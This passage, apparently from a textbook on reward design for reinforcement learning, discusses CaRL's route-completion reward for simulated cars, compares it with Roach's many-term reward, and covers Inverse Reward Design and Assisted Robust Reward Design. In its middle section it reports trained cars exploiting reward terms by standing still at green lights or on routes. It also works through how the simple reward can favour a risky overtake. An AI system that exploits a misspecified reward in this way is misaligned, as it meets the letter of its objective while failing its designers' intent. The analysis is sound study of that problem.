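Each term that a designer removes also removes a weight. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained simulated cars with a reward built around one quantity, the percentage of the route completed. At each step the car receives

r = (route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 when the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower when it breaks that rule. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts a penalty T of 1.

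Each route offers at most 100 points, so the agent cannot collect unlimited reward by repeating a loop. Multiplying the reward by a penalty factor also makes minor penalties easy to interpret. If speeding has a factor of 0.8, a car that speeds all the way collects 80 points instead of 100, regardless of route length or time step. Driving faster earns those points sooner but does not increase the total.

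Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with that of Roach, an earlier system that adds up terms for speed, position and direction. Roach's reward relies on hand-written rules for the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to wait through green lights because they could collect the reward for standing still when the light turned red again. The table shows the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The batch size is the number of recorded steps the program uses for each network update.

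| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the simpler reward did worse than Roach's, as expected from a reward that gives less guidance. With larger batches, cars trained on Roach's reward got stuck in a local optimum. On many routes they stood still, because doing so already earned the rewards for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that large batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise help training escape, but they did not test this. The comparison may also put Roach's reward at a disadvantage, because its designers chose the weights for a different training setup.

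Larger batches let many simulators run in parallel, so Jaeger and colleagues could train on 300 million steps instead of 10 million. This raised their system's score from 31 to 64. Roach's original version scored 22, and a rule-based planner given advance knowledge of which scenarios would occur scored 73. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the same method scored 90.6 when other cars reacted to it, below a rule-based planner's 92.1.

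Gigaflow's policy scored 93.8 on the same nuPlan test with a reward of nine terms, most of them with randomised weights. This shows that a reward with many terms can work at a very large scale. The two results do not show which reward is better, because Gigaflow's policy also trained on about 2,000 times as many steps.

The simple reward still depends on hand-set trade-offs, because the designer chooses every factor p, which violations end the episode and the size of T. A car that crashes also loses the reward for the rest of the route. Ignoring discounting, it loses 51 points in total if it crashes halfway but only 6 if it crashes with 5% of the route left, although the damage would be the same.

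The reward also fails the test from the driving audit. A car that crashes halfway collects 49 points, while one that stays parked collects none. A car stuck halfway behind a stopped lorry would score more on average by overtaking than by waiting forever, even with a 98% chance of a crash. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small on purpose, so that untrained cars would not learn to stay parked. The best policy still completes the route without violations, but the reward gives poor guidance when no safe way forward exists.

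They list other limitations. Only discounting encourages a car to arrive sooner, and the acceleration limits are loose enough that passengers might find the ride uncomfortable. In nuPlan, each simulation continues after the car finishes its route, so they had to add a reward for every step without a serious violation. Learning algorithms that depend more on immediate feedback than PPO does might also struggle with such a simple reward.

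### Treating hand-set weights as evidence

Weights that a designer has checked in a few test scenes show that the resulting behaviour was good there, but they may be wrong elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should interpret the weights with this in mind. The method assumes that the probability of a designer choosing weights w̃ when the true weights are w is proportional to

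exp(β × return under w of the policy trained with w̃)

where the return comes from the test scenes and β expresses how reliably the designer picks good weights. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w.

Suppose a designer tests a collision weight of 4 in the crossing where walkers can rush or wait. The walkers wait, and the designer is satisfied. The true weight might be 1, 4 or 10, all equally likely beforehand. If β = 1 and the designer was choosing between one weight that produces rushing and one that produces waiting, the probabilities become:

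| True weight | Score of rushing | Score of waiting | Chance of choosing waiting | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −16.2 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 4 | −18 | −16.8 | 77% | 43% |
| 10 | −30 | −18 | 100% | 56% |

The choice almost rules out a weight of 1 but can't distinguish 4 from 10, because both make waiting the better policy.

The difference matters in a new scene. Suppose a brisk crossing takes 20 seconds with one collision, and a cautious one takes 26 seconds with 0.1 collisions. The cautious crossing is better if the weight is above 6.7. An agent that takes the weight of 4 literally crosses briskly, while one that averages over the three possible weights uses about 7.3 and crosses cautiously. The averaging agent's choice depends on which weights the designer considered possible beforehand. Without the 10, it would cross briskly.

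Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where the designer had set rewards for grass and dirt but had never seen lava. When lava appeared in a new map, an agent that treated the reward as correct walked through it, while an agent that was uncertain about the reward and planned for the bad possibilities went around it.

This caution can make an agent too timid when many weights remain plausible, so it helps to ask the designer for more information, as He and Dragan (2021) do in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. Their program searches for environments where the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour and shows them to the designer, who revises the reward. In the example, it would present the new scene before anyone used the crowd there, and the designer's reaction would help decide between weights of 4 and 10. In a simplified driving task, the method improved the car's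 behaviour in unseen environments faster than ordinary revision did.

This approach addresses a weakness of trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed, which is that some designers may never have seen the layout in which their reward failed. Its main drawback is the computation needed to predict the behaviour that each plausible set of weights would produce. A weight-conditioned policy could greatly reduce that computation, since one trained network can approximate the behaviour for every set.
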